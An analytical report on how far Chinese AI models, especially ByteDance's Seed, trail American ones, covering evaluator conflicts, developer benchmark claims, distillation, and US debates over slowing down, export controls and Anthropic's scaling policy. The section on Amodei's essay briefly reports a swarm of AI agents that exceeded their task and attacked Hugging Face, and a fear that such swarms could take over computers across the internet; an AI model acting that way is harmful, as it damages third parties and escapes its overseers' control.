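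DeepSeek's results differ widely between the two lists. V4.1 Flash had 80% of the leader's score on SuperCLUE but only 55% on the new index, where it was level with GLM-5.3. SuperCLUE may have used questions that resemble DeepSeek's training data, or its tasks may simply have suited the model. Either way, a Chinese model's place on one list is only a rough guide to its place on the other.

Money is a more ordinary reason for caution. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used its score of 75.35 on a SuperCLUE image test in December 2025 to advertise its model as the best in China. An evaluator whose rankings companies quote in their advertising has some reason to stay on good terms with them, but it also has a reason to protect its reputation.

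Other Chinese evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs the testing platform OpenCompass, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) runs another, FlagEval. Both institutes have also trained their own models, so they may rank their own work alongside ByteDance's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests AI products, belongs to the ministry that oversees the industry. CAISI has a similar problem because it is a US government body.

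The HKU Business School AI Evaluation Lab looks more independent than most, because its university doesn't sell a model that competes with Doubao. The lab promises "transparent, unbiased" evaluation on its home page but doesn't say there who pays for it. One author of the 2026 image report works for Linklogis, a financial technology company. The lab has published many results that would embarrass Chinese developers, including Doubao's 20 points on the Olympiad problems.

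### A test of internet slang

Academic papers sometimes also include Seed. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand *chouxiang* ("abstract"), a style of Chinese slang. Its users replace words with emoji or homophones, and sometimes split characters into their parts, such as writing 行吧 ("that's OK") as 彳亍口巴.

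The researchers, from Inner Mongolia University, collected 1,099 examples of slang and made six tasks from them. Doubao-Seed-1.8 picked the right meaning from a list 94% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2. It also beat GPT-5.2 at choosing the phrase that best fitted a conversation, by 78% to 56%. It was the best at recognising the writer's intent, but scored only 32%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was better at translating the slang into standard Chinese, and GPT-5.2 was slightly better at identifying how an expression was built.

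These differences are real, even though the two multiple-choice tasks probably had only about 100 questions each. They show that ByteDance's model knows how young people write on the Chinese internet, which isn't surprising for a company that runs some of China's most popular apps, but they are almost no evidence of whether it can repair software or solve a new scientific problem. If an index gave this test the same weight as PortBench, it would show a smaller Chinese lag for a reason that doesn't matter to people worried about an AI race.

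The data are also public now, so high scores from later models will mean less than Doubao's.

### Getting hold of American models in China

Evaluators in China and Hong Kong have the opposite access problem from CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their leading models in mainland China, and OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude Hong Kong. A tester there can quickly buy access to Seed but needs an indirect route to GPT or Claude, such as an account with a foreign cloud company, a partner abroad or a reseller.

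Evaluators in China and Hong Kong do have ways to access American models. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.2 through an API, and SuperCLUE has tested many American models. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they accessed the 13 American models in their study. Automatic mode is a feature of the ChatGPT app, so they may have typed in at least some of the GPT-5 questions by hand.

A reseller might substitute a cheaper model or limit how long the real one can reason. Either would lower the American models' scores and make Chinese models look less far behind.

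Leaving out American models also makes the lag look shorter. HK01's account of SuperCLUE's November round mentions neither a Claude model nor GPT-6 Astra, although Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index at the time. If SuperCLUE could not test them, the best American model may have been capable of scoring above Gemini's 74 points, which would put Kimi more than 12 points behind.

Open weights don't guarantee that evaluators can test a model. Jiang and colleagues left out Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download, citing local deployment constraints. Evaluators in Hong Kong also can't access every Chinese model equally well. When the same team measured speed and cost, they left out four models, two of them Chinese, because they couldn't run the models locally or found no public API.

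### Using Chinese tests to place Seed

The access problem matters much less when a Chinese evaluator compares two Chinese models. The evaluator can use both through official services, and questions in Chinese give neither an obvious advantage. Foreign evaluators have already compared the open-weight models with American ones, so a Chinese test that includes both Seed and one of them can link the two sets of results.

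SuperCLUE's 492-question round allows a rough version of this. The round found Seed 2.0 Pro about as good as V4 Pro, and CAISI found V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. ByteDance had already scored a build of Seed 2.0 Pro by mid-February, about two months before V4 came out. If that build was as good as V4 Pro on CAISI's kind of test, a Chinese company had reached GPT-5's level after about six months. An estimate based on V4 alone would in that case have overstated the lag by about two months.

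The statistical error in this link is small. Near a score of 50%, a four-point error corresponds to about 28 points on CAISI's scale, or half a month of American progress at the rate of the previous eight months. The choice of tests could easily matter more. SuperCLUE's round had no equivalent of the hacking and abstract reasoning tests on which V4 did badly, and Seed might have done better or worse on those. SuperCLUE also probably tested a later build than the February one. Another open-weight model, such as GLM-5, might have reached the same level just as early, in which case leaving out Seed would have made no difference.

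An evaluator who used SuperCLUE's questions and left out ByteDance would have found the same gap between the best Chinese and American models in November, because three Chinese companies with open-weight models had scored well above Seed 2.1 Pro. The finding would change only if the error were much larger than the MiMo result suggests, or if the evaluator tested a skill that SuperCLUE didn't, such as understanding images.

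A foreign institute could cheaply test whether to trust the Hong Kong lab's scores by working with the lab. The lab could run an agreed set of public benchmarks on Seed, Kimi and GLM with identical settings, while the institute ran the same benchmarks on its own copies of Kimi and GLM. If their scores for Kimi and GLM matched, the institute would have good reason to trust the lab's score for Seed, even without an account on Volcano Engine.

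## Scores and other evidence from the developers themselves

ByteDance tested Seed 2.0 on more than a hundred benchmarks, far more than any outside evaluator has run on it. The company sells the model, so its scores need careful reading. They are still useful as a rough ceiling, because a developer has little reason to publish scores lower than its model can reach.

### What ByteDance reported for Seed 2.0

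ByteDance launched Seed 2.0 on 14 February 2026. It claimed that the largest version, Pro, matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on complex reasoning and multi-step tasks at about a tenth of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) is more modest, reporting that Seed has "considerable gaps with Claude in terms of coding" and fairly obvious gaps with Gemini in knowledge of rare facts.

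The two coding scores below are ByteDance's figures as The Decoder lists them, and the rest are from the model card.

| Benchmark | Seed 2.0 Pro | Best American score in ByteDance's comparison | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real programs) | 76.5 | 80.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Rivals get the higher of their published score and ByteDance's own measurement |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 55.8 | 62.4 (GPT-5.2) | Same rule for rivals; three tasks dropped, the rest run in ByteDance's own agent software |
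| SimpleQA Verified (rare facts) | 36.0 | 72.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | No outside tools |
| FActScore (accuracy of long answers) | 71.2 | 92.6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | No outside tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 37.5 | 57.5 (GPT-5.2) | No outside tools |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 89.3 | 86.6 (GPT-5.2) | No outside tools |

The lag depends heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the oldest American model ahead of Seed in ByteDance's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2. It came out in September 2025, so Seed was at least four and a half months behind. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.9, ahead of Seed, and was three months old. On IMOAnswerBench, no American model in the comparison matched Seed, so there was no lag.

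Seed's worst result may be on hallucination, the tendency to state made-up facts. FActScore splits a long answer into single statements and checks each one. About 29% of Seed's statements were unsupported, compared with 7–9% for the four American models. ByteDance still describes Seed's resistance to hallucination as "competitive". Seed also scored 54.0 on a test of finding details in very long texts, where GPT-5.2 scored 89.4. ByteDance says this weakness has little effect on users.

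ByteDance's claim to be among the leaders in mathematics looks fair. Seed was roughly tied with GPT-5.2, leading by half a point on BeyondAIME, a set of hard problems, and trailing by three points on the AIME 2026 competition. Gemini 3 Pro beat both on MathArenaApex, where even the best model solved only a quarter of the problems.

ByteDance makes its strongest claims about images and video. *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) reports the best scores on most major visual benchmarks and third place on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. American companies caught up quickly. ByteDance's results page, as updated in late April, gives scores for both Seed 2.0 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on eleven image benchmarks. Seed was ahead on only four, all of which tested perception or visual knowledge. On one of these, which tests whether a model's answers match what a picture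 shows rather than what such pictures usually show, Seed scored 77.4, Gemini 73.5 and GPT-5.4 42.8.

Seed still looked strong in video reasoning, scoring 77.8 on one test against 59.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. But ByteDance had used the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in its image comparisons, and an outsider would want to see that model's score on the video test before calling Seed the leader.

### How accurate scores can mislead

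A developer can mislead readers with true statements by choosing which models to compare its own with. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, Seed scored 68.7, GPT-5.2 67.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 73.8. ByteDance presented this result as a win over GPT-5.2 in its launch post, but cited the same score in the model card as an example of Seed's gap with Gemini. The card also seems to contain a mistake. ByteDance writes in the text that Seed leads on the medical test HealthBench, but the table lists 57.7 for Seed and 63.3 for GPT-5.2.

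Scores with the same label can also come from different tests. GDPval measures how well models do professional work such as writing reports. The researchers at ByteDance Seed selected a subset that they considered reliable and marked the answers automatically, and in their launch post they call a version of the test "GDPVal - Diamond". The April results page uses only the label "GDPval" and lists 54.4% for Seed 2.0 Pro and 13.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models scored within two points of each other on GPQA-Diamond, so a fourfold difference on office work suggests that the tasks, the marking or the setup put Gemini at a disadvantage. These numbers aren't comparable with GDPval scores from other companies.

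Developers also have to decide which tasks are fair. ByteDance reasonably removed agent tasks whose official solution failed the task's own check or whose results changed from run to run. It also dropped three of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because of network restrictions and security concerns. Counting all three as failures would lower Seed's score by about two points, but wouldn't change the ranking, because Seed was already behind.

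The number of attempts can matter much more. For a set of 200 university-level problems that require formal proofs, ByteDance counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts with probability

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

ByteDance could report either 10% or 57% for the same model. It labels the results clearly, but a reader who sees only the headline number might compare it with a single-attempt score.

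The token budget, which limits how much a model can write while working out its answer, has a similar effect. A developer tends to give its own model a large budget and knows which prompts work best for it, but has less reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's model. On agent tests, ByteDance compensates by giving rivals the higher of two scores. That rule is generous, but ByteDance doesn't say it did the same for knowledge and mathematics tests.

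A developer can report different scores for the same model. ByteDance reported that the February build of Seed 2.0 Pro scored 50.0 in the model card and 53.5 on the April page on BABE, a biology test that ByteDance designed. It may have corrected an error or changed a setting. The 3.5-point difference is larger than many of the leads that developers advertise.

Contamination is harder to spot from outside, but the model card allows a crude check. When ByteDance launched Seed 2.0, questions from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition had been public for a year, while students had taken AIME 2026 only days earlier. A model that had memorised the older questions should do noticeably worse on the new ones. Seed 2.0 Pro scored 98.3 on the 2025 questions and 94.2 on the 2026 ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.0 to 97.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. Each year's set has 30 questions, so Seed's drop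 amounts to little more than one question. This is reassuring about mathematics, but it doesn't test for contamination in the other benchmarks.

Olympiad medals need the same caution. ByteDance reports that Seed 2.0 Pro scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. OpenAI and Google had announced the same score in July 2025, within days of the competition. By the time ByteDance reported its result in February 2026, solutions were widely available online, so its score is weaker evidence of the same ability. Even at face value, the result puts ByteDance seven months behind OpenAI and Google.

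### Seed 2.1 and what came after

ByteDance's June announcement of Seed 2.1 gives most results in words rather than numbers. ByteDance claims that Seed 2.1 Pro has the highest score on GDPval and on two tests of reading charts and measurements, and that Seed 2.1 has the highest score on MobileWorld, a test of operating a phone. On other benchmarks, including ProgramBench (writing whole programs) and OSWorld (using a computer), it says only that Seed is competitive, which probably means Seed isn't first.

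ByteDance built at least four of the benchmarks itself. They test skills such as drawing a floor plan from photographs and working in design software. In-house tests can be good and may fit what customers want better than public ones, but outsiders can't rerun them or see whether ByteDance developed the model and the test together.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, is more informative because, as ByteDance points out, it was so new that developers had little time to prepare for it. ByteDance places Seed 2.1 Pro in the "top tier" of the models tested. The announcement also reports that the Seed 2.1 preview ranked eighth on Code Arena, with 1,539 points.

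The headline of 杨's report for DoNews says that Seed 2.1 matches GPT-5.5 in three abilities, but the text of ByteDance's announcement doesn't compare the two models. ByteDance concedes that Seed has room to improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and on research problems.

Seed 2.1 still seems to have been ByteDance's main language model in mid-November. On 12 November, the company added Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Doubao Work, its product for office tasks, according to IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型，同步上线额度消耗倍率与限时优惠*. Until then, users could choose only between Doubao 2.1 Lite and Doubao 2.1 Pro. The change is weak evidence that ByteDance's own model was not clearly the best in China. A company with a clear lead would have less need to offer competitors' models, but customers like choice, and ByteDance already sold rivals' models on its cloud.

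A week later, ByteDance released SeedRealtime 1.0, which takes part in live video calls, through its cloud service. IT之家's *豆包实时音视频通话模型 1.0 API 全量上线，可实现边看边听边说全模态实时交互* repeats the claim that it has half as many problems with conversational timing as older systems that chain several models together. That could be an advance for a voice assistant, but it doesn't help place Seed on a scale like CAISI's.

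### Would DeepSeek's discount fit ByteDance?

DeepSeek's figures implied a lag about six months shorter than the one CAISI found. ByteDance claimed that Seed 2.0 matched GPT-5.2, which was two months old when Seed 2.0 launched. If ByteDance's figures also understated the lag by six months, Seed 2.0 was about eight months behind. The SuperCLUE comparison in the previous section gave a lag of about six months.

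Most of the discount came from the choice of tests, so the right correction for ByteDance depends on which tests it left out. The calculation instead treats the discount as if DeepSeek had exaggerated its scores by a fixed amount.

ByteDance published its score on at least one test that DeepSeek's report left out. The test, ARC-AGI-2, was one of those on which CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind, and ByteDance's score was 20 points below GPT-5.2's. Subtracting DeepSeek's full discount would therefore count a weakness that ByteDance had already disclosed against it twice. However, the agent tests named in ByteDance's model card cover coding, web search and using software, but not hacking, which V4 also did badly at.

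In a second example, CAISI measured GLM-5.2's coding ability as well below what Z.ai had claimed. Two cases are enough to expect that developers will usually overstate their models' abilities, but they are a poor guide to how much a third developer does so. ByteDance's scores could need a larger discount, because DeepSeek and Z.ai know that anyone can download their weights and check their claims. They could also need a smaller one if ByteDance avoids training on the answers of other companies' models, as its founder says, since such training might help a model more on familiar kinds of questions than on new ones.

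A test-by-test comparison of ByteDance's scores with CAISI's measurements of V4 Pro is more useful. On SWE-bench Verified, ByteDance claims 76.5 for Seed 2.0 Pro, and CAISI measured 74 for V4 Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores are 88.9 and 90. On ARC-AGI-2, they are 37.5 and 46, though ByteDance probably used the public puzzles and CAISI used the semi-private ones. Because the setups differ, gaps of two or three points mean little.

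Seed 2.0 Pro came out about two months before V4 Pro and, by ByteDance's own scores, was about as good on these tests, or worse if those scores are inflated. The scores therefore make a large hidden lead in coding or science unlikely.

The April results page supports the same conclusion. On that page, ByteDance compared Seed 2.0 Pro with GPT-5.4 Mini, the small model that CAISI rated slightly below V4 overall. Seed scored higher in mathematics and web research (77.3 against 61.3 on BrowseComp), but lower on Terminal-Bench (55.8 against 60.0) and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test (46.9 against 54.4).

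### Why ByteDance says it won't distil

In August 2026, news outlets reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had explained part of the gap. He told a Seed team meeting in July that ByteDance would not use distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) as a shortcut, even if this left it behind Chinese competitors. 杨 relayed the story for DoNews from The Information, an American publication that had spoken to two employees. *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) also reported the remarks.

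Distillation saves time and computing power because the new model can copy working solutions, and ideally the reasoning behind them, instead of finding them by trial and error. Employees said ByteDance's refusal to distill is one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese labs. They said the internal argument over distillation intensifies whenever a Chinese competitor releases a strong open-weight model.

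The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, published a similar account based on its own sources in the company. Zhang told staff to accept delayed gratification rather than use other companies' output to climb leaderboards, according to Reuters' summary in The Standard, *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. The Paper also reported that ByteDance strictly forbids distilling open-weight models and monitors API use to enforce the ban, according to *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

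The employees' view that ByteDance is behind seems more believable than their explanation for it. Employees rarely gain by telling reporters that their company trails its rivals, and these employees may have used models that outsiders haven't seen. But saying that ByteDance is behind because it refuses to copy is a flattering excuse. ByteDance also has a political reason to publicize its refusal, since the US Treasury Secretary has warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions or trade blacklists over distillation. No outsider has checked what went into Seed's training data.

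ByteDance has had other problems that could explain a lag. In April, DoNews reported that more than 70 people had left ByteDance's Seed team in about a year, 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent (the story is listed in *字节Seed*, the site's running list of stories about the team). In August, ByteDance reportedly reorganised the team and created four new departments. The company has also put a lot of work into video, which may have taken staff and chips away from coding.

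According to a 7 August report on the same list, ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Zhang reportedly wanted the team to aim for the highest possible intelligence, focusing on programming, and to care less about a short-term lead. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the model would take up more than 2.5 terabytes, compared with about 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3.

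Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the total doesn't determine how capable a model is or how much computing power it needs. More importantly, the report describes a discussion, so it isn't evidence that ByteDance had a stronger model in 2026, though it is a reason to check the company's position again in 2027.

### What ByteDance's computing power can predict

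ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't have to publish how many chips it has or what it spends on them. A sound estimate of its computing power for training would need those figures, plus the share of its chips that it uses to train language models. ByteDance does publicise how much customers use its models.

According to DataNorth's *ByteDance releases Seed 2.1 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo*, ByteDance says its Doubao models handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, over ten times as many as a year earlier. The research firm IDC puts Volcano Engine's share of China's market for AI models sold through public clouds at 49.5%. 世界新聞網's *反擊美相關指控* cites an estimate that ByteDance's model business brings in $4 billion a year, more than all other Chinese model companies combined.

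A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Running a model takes about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, and training takes about six. Suppose the average Doubao model uses 20 billion parameters per token. Then 180 trillion tokens a day would take

2 × (20 × 10^9) × (180 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 calculations.

If the proposed 5-trillion-parameter model used 250 billion parameters per token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, its training would take about 7.5 × 10^25 calculations, roughly as many as Doubao performs in ten days.

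All three assumptions are guesses, and the answer could easily be several times too high or too low. Services also reuse earlier work when text repeats, so many of the 180 trillion tokens took very little computation. Chips good enough for answering questions may be poorly suited to training. Still, a company that can serve so many users can probably find the hardware for a very large training run if it makes that a priority.

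Computing power is most useful for predicting how one developer's models will improve. If a team keeps its methods the same and trains with ten times as much computing power, its next model will usually be better. Computing power is much less useful for ranking companies, because they differ in their data, their training methods and how they divide their chips between training and serving customers. ByteDance seems to be a good example, since its own employees say it trails Chinese labs with far smaller businesses.

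### Doubao's hundred million users

Doubao was China's most popular AI chatbot, with 155 million weekly users, according to figures the research firm QuestMobile published in late December 2025. DeepSeek was second, with 81.6 million. It seems natural to conclude that people choose Doubao because its model is the best, and that Western evaluators have been studying weaker models.

But people also choose chatbots because they are free, convenient or well advertised. In February 2026, Alibaba began spending 3 billion yuan on coupons for food and drink bought through its Qwen app. The Straits Times reports that Qwen's daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million, only 23 million fewer than Doubao had on the same day. Qwen's model can't have improved that much in the same period.

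Image and video generation had a lot to do with Doubao's growth, according to the summary of a December report on DoNews' list, which says the app had passed 100 million daily users. QuestMobile's February figures imply 81 million, so the two sources probably count users differently. Doubao's user base is very large by either count, but user counts don't measure how well it does tasks such as fixing a difficult bug.

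A company with so many users also has a strong reason to give them a cheap, fast model. ByteDance writes that it designed Seed 2.0 for large-scale use, with attention to speed and images. Its business customers use Seed mostly to process documents and other unstructured information, and much less for coding. People can be happy with a model for these purposes even if it is months behind the frontier in programming or science.

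Doubao's popularity gives ByteDance a huge supply of real requests to learn from, which smaller labs lack. The company uses 912 cases based on customer requests to test how well Seed follows complicated Chinese instructions. Seed 2.0 Pro scored only about two points higher than Seed 1.8 overall, but 15 points higher at keeping to a requested tone, such as sarcasm. Doubao's users may well notice the improvement in tone more than a better score on PortBench.

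## How the estimates are used in arguments about an AI race

Donald Trump and Dario Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether its lead allows a slowdown. In September 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and opposed a slowdown because he thought the US must not lose its lead.

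The lag matters in this dispute because it limits how long American companies could slow down before a Chinese company caught up. If evaluators have missed a Chinese model two or three months closer to the frontier, the real lead is about a third shorter than an estimate of seven or eight months. But both sides also rely on assumptions that no benchmark can test, such as how Chinese companies would react to an American slowdown, and these usually matter more than a missing model would.

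### Can a lead of several months pay for safety?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

He proposes three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

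Amodei does not want China to take the lead in the meantime. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

These measures matter more to Amodei's plan than the exact lag does. He hopes that slowing down could buy an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but most estimates of China's lag are shorter than a year. If American companies reach such a level a year later than they otherwise would, and a Chinese company seven months behind keeps its current pace, the Chinese company gets there five months before them. With a four-month lag, it gets there eight months before them. The plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, whichever estimate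 is right.

A shorter delay would use up less of the American lead. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead and a third of a four-month lead. But a delay at one company may not reduce the American lead at all, since OpenAI or Google could release the next leading model in the meantime.

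Outsiders can't verify the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

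### If only the United States slows down

Trump's position has support from commentators such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The usual reasoning is that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and eventually pass the Americans. A simple formula gives the time they would need:

T = L / (c − u)

Here L is the lag in months, and u and c are the American and Chinese rates of progress during the slowdown, each as a share of the American rate before the slowdown. The table shows what happens if the United States slows to half its earlier rate (u = 0.5).

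| Lag at the start | Months until China catches up at full speed | Months until China catches up if it slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 14 | 28 |
| 9 months | 18 | 36 |

If the lag is four months instead of seven, China catches up about 40% sooner. But if Chinese companies slow by only a quarter, catching up takes twice as long, and if they slow by half, they never catch up.

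Even in the worst case in the table, the United States could go at half speed for eight months before China drew level. So a small lead doesn't rule out every slowdown. Anyone who rules them all out must also believe that China would do irreversible harm with even a brief lead, or that American companies couldn't speed up again in time. "Whoever wins AI wins" expresses the first belief, and a more accurate estimate of the lag wouldn't show whether that belief is true.

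If closed Chinese models prove weaker than the open ones, the measured lag and the times in the table don't change. Someone who opposed a slowdown when the lag was seven months would have no new reason to change their mind.

### Would Chinese companies slow down too?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argues in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese AI companies would slow down if American ones did, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. It compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying just behind the leader. Chinese companies can distil American models, copy techniques that already work, and buy training data for much less once it is a few months old. They may also steal secrets.

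The article starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. It adds two months because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Tech Trenches cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from February to June 2026, as an example. If Epoch's estimate left out a Chinese model that was two or three months closer to the American ones, the omission would roughly cancel this correction.

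ChinaTalk then asks how far behind China would be without American models to follow. It relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that lead, 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

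If the true gap is four months, the other nine months need an explanation. Chinese companies may gain more from following than IFP thinks, in which case an American slowdown would slow them even more. Or computing power may matter less, in which case they might keep advancing on their own. The shorter lag would fit either explanation, but the two have opposite implications for policy.

ByteDance could help tell them apart, because it says it doesn't distil. If Seed were as good as the models of companies that do, distillation would look less valuable. By November, Seed had fallen far behind Kimi on SuperCLUE's tests, and the US government has accused Kimi's developer of distillation. This fits ChinaTalk's argument, but the evidence is weak because ByteDance had other problems that could explain its lag. The comparison is still a practical reason for foreign evaluators to test Seed, even if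 it isn't the best Chinese model.

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. If American companies keep building at full speed but delay each release by another six months for safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on how much computing power American companies may use, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead. The article concludes that the US probably wouldn't lose its lead in either case and could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

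American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, Chinese companies should fall further behind even without a slowdown. But they would also depend less on American models, so a later slowdown would hold them back less than ChinaTalk expects.

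### Is computing power the real lead?

Some supporters of a slowdown don't rely on the lag. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is computing power for AI, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. As AI improves, a country can use that power to run more automated researchers and AI workers across the economy. On this view, losing a few months of research matters little if the US keeps its advantage in computing power.

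Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar case. It starts from a tenfold American advantage, which it equates to a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety measures would have so small an effect by comparison that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt the American position.

Converting computing power into months is very uncertain. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, so that each doubling adds the same number of months, IFP's figures give

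lead ≈ 13 months × log(advantage) / log(16)

A ninefold advantage is then worth about 10 months, and a tenfold advantage about 11. Astral Codex Ten's upper estimate for a tenfold advantage is more than twice as long. The difference between these estimates is much larger than the two or three months that a missing Chinese model might account for.

A closer Chinese model would weaken Parrack's argument only if it showed that Chinese companies need less computing power to reach the same level. Parrack also considers that the argument could fail if China pools its computing power while American companies can't, or if export controls fail during a slowdown.

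### Export controls and the missing comparison

Amodei wants the US to keep its chip controls while it negotiates with China. His November essay backs three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had argued for controls a year earlier, when Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

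The lag alone can't show whether the controls work. Supporters can credit the controls for an eight-month lag and cite a four-month lag as a reason to tighten them. Opponents can say the controls are unnecessary if China is eight months behind and have failed if it is four months behind. Both sides need to know how far behind China would be without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says this is the right question and that he expects the race would be much tighter. His expectation can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe a China that had unlimited access to American chips.

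Direct evidence about chips is more useful here. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. A Huawei chip that had been on sale for three months was behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. China is therefore more than three years behind in chips by this measure, but less than a year behind in models.

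Chinese companies partly make up for their shortage of computing power by distilling other companies' models, renting chips abroad and smuggling chips in, so chip controls affect their models less than the hardware gap suggests. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes this shortage partly to limited capital, which would remain if the controls ended.

If ByteDance's closed models are weaker than Moonshot's open ones, that is weak evidence against the view that chips decide the race, since ByteDance has a far larger business. ByteDance may use most of its chips to answer users' questions rather than to train models. More chips could also help every Chinese developer without helping the richest one most.

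### A safety policy that depends on holding the lead

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to delay dangerous models in some cases, but one of these requirements applies only while Anthropic believes it is well ahead.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the version that replaced them in February 2026 the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to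 revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the lead matters once Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model. This is roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one developed when AI's contribution had doubled the speed of progress. If Anthropic also has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

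Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months. Suppose its model crosses the threshold when the best tested Chinese model is seven months behind, but ByteDance has an untested closed model that might be four months behind. Anthropic would have to decide whether four months counts as "soon" and whether it lacks clear evidence because the ByteDance model is untested, in which case the commitment would not take effect.

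Missing information about competitors makes a mandatory delay less likely, whereas safety rules usually require more caution when there is more uncertainty about a danger. The arrangement makes sense if a more reckless company is likely to develop the same capabilities first, but it also lets Anthropic interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to apply these commitments and will have to use its judgment.

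If closed Chinese models prove weaker than the open ones, Anthropic has stronger evidence that it leads China. But the policy also covers American competitors, and Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead would therefore usually depend on how close OpenAI is. China's lag would determine the answer only if Anthropic were far ahead of every other American company, or if the American companies had all agreed to slow down together.

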